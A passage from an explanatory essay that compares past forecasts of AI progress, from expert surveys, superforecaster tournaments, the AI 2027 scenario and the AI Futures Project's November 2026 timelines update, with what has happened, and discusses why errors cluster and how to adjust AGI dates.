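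Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, adds that superforecasters usually gave lower estimates than experts and that the gap was widest on AI. If AI progress exceeds both forecasts, the lower one is less accurate, which supports Todd's order. One team had warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the highest forecast for the time horizon, just ahead of the experts, and a slightly earlier AGI date. In 2022, by contrast, their median date for a system that could pass four tests of general ability was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. The questions and many of the people were different, so this is only weak evidence that superforecasters have adjusted faster. They were still too cautious about revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning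 at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July.

Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the first ESPAI and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Yet the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both can be true, because researchers may judge the average pace across 32 tasks fairly well and still be badly wrong about where progress will come. By 2023, AI was writing school essays but could not fold laundry or play the video game Angry Birds well enough to meet the milestone.

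### Forecasts that were too bold

AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might take over its own development within a few years, is the best-known forecast of rapid progress. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

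Elon Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is a few weeks away, and his prediction can probably come true only under one of the looser definitions. *2025 in AI predictions* records a safer prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose, that at least one AI company would *claim* to have built AGI by 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman's remark in September comes close to fulfilling it. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may be too high.

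Published predictions that are graded on a fixed date do not always underestimate the pace of progress. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is part of a yearly series whose writers grade their own earlier predictions. They judged two of their ten predictions from 2025 correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Many of these predictions concern politics or business, where an event may not happen however good the models are.

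Predicting an economic upheaval from the test scores would also have been a mistake. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. The work-task figures in the table fit this. AI use at work somewhat exceeded the forecast, but by far less than the mathematics and programming scores did.

### From test scores to AGI dates

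These results are a reason to move AGI forecasts earlier, since people who underestimated the pace of progress have probably overestimated the time left. How much earlier is unclear, because LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and a model can score 94% on FrontierMath without being able to run a hospital's accounts for a month. Test problems have clear answers, so developers can train models on similar ones, which is harder to do for most jobs.

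Part of the underestimate may also come from how people read test scores. Todd says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same number of points each year will make forecasts that are much too low in the middle of the scale. That mistake is easy to correct, and correcting it would not change an AGI date that someone had reached another way.

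In the survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late scored about the same. Accuracy in forecasting the next year therefore does not seem to be related to when someone expects AGI.

It is also unclear which AGI forecast one should correct. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a questionnaire afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, though that deadline was 20 years later. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much. Hadshar notes that the questionnaire, unlike the tournament, offered no reward for accuracy, but the change in definition more likely explains the lower probability.

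The errors also tend to come together. If AI in general moves faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low at once, and a run of misses is then much weaker evidence than it looks. When every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the average of n errors is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

equivalent number of independent questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

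With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, eight questions are equivalent to 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The three Millennium Prize forecasts are an extreme case because a single event could settle them all. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, 60% by 2040. If the institute accepts the September proof, all three will resolve as "yes", with Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The average would be 0.54, about twice as bad as answering 50% each time. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so even the 2027 forecast was not necessarily foolish.

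### A revision in under three months

The newest ESPAI answers are two years old, and LEAP's AGI forecast dates from before either of the proofs. A small team can update its forecasts faster. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, issued forecasts in August 2026 and replaced them on 10 November. The new forecasts, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), give an earlier date for a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, a company has one if it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI.

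In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster AI progress than the rest of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. In November, all six authors thought it likely to happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. By contrast, LEAP's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, on a definition that is, if anything, easier to meet.

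Their main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same result:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the same sum then gives anything from 1.2 to 2.4. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. The team therefore tried several ways of projecting the new figures forward:

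| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| The team's existing model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of how much more work staff say they get done with AI | Mid-2028 |

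The authors say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They have only preliminary ideas about why the old model failed. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. The first line moves later if the model must also match a much smaller speed-up in May. The authors also warn that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and METR's trial with developers gives good reason to take that warning seriously.

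The four dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it about one company. Lifland and colleagues also use the forecast to call for an industry-wide pause. Their team had moved away from 2027 before returning to it, as the last words of their title, "in 2027 After All", indicate. The team can update faster than a survey, which is an advantage if METR's estimate holds up. If the true figure turns out to be near the bottom of METR's range, the team will have reacted quickly to noise. The forecast will be easier to check than most statements about AGI, by the end of 2027 at the latest.

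### What engineers have put on record

Practising engineers have contributed almost nothing to this record. The closest thing to a collection of their forecasts is a questionnaire on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, whose readers probably include many engineers but are not a representative sample of the profession. Carlini (2025) asked them for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. On one question, about how well AI would do against people in a programming contest, no possible result fell within more than half of the ranges, so at least half the readers will be wrong. Only a tenth would be if their confidence were justified. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. It is too early to say whether the readers expected AI to progress too quickly or too slowly.

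METR's 2025 trial checked practising engineers' forecasts against the outcome. The engineers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. They overrated the tools they already had, whereas most of the mistakes above came from panels underrating future tools. A person could easily make both mistakes at once.

A few more of their forecasts come due soon. The respondents to METR's 2026 survey made forecasts for March 2027, though METR will have trouble checking them without a better measure than the workers' own impressions. The Incredible Holk feared his skills might be worthless as early as that month. Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until 2035.
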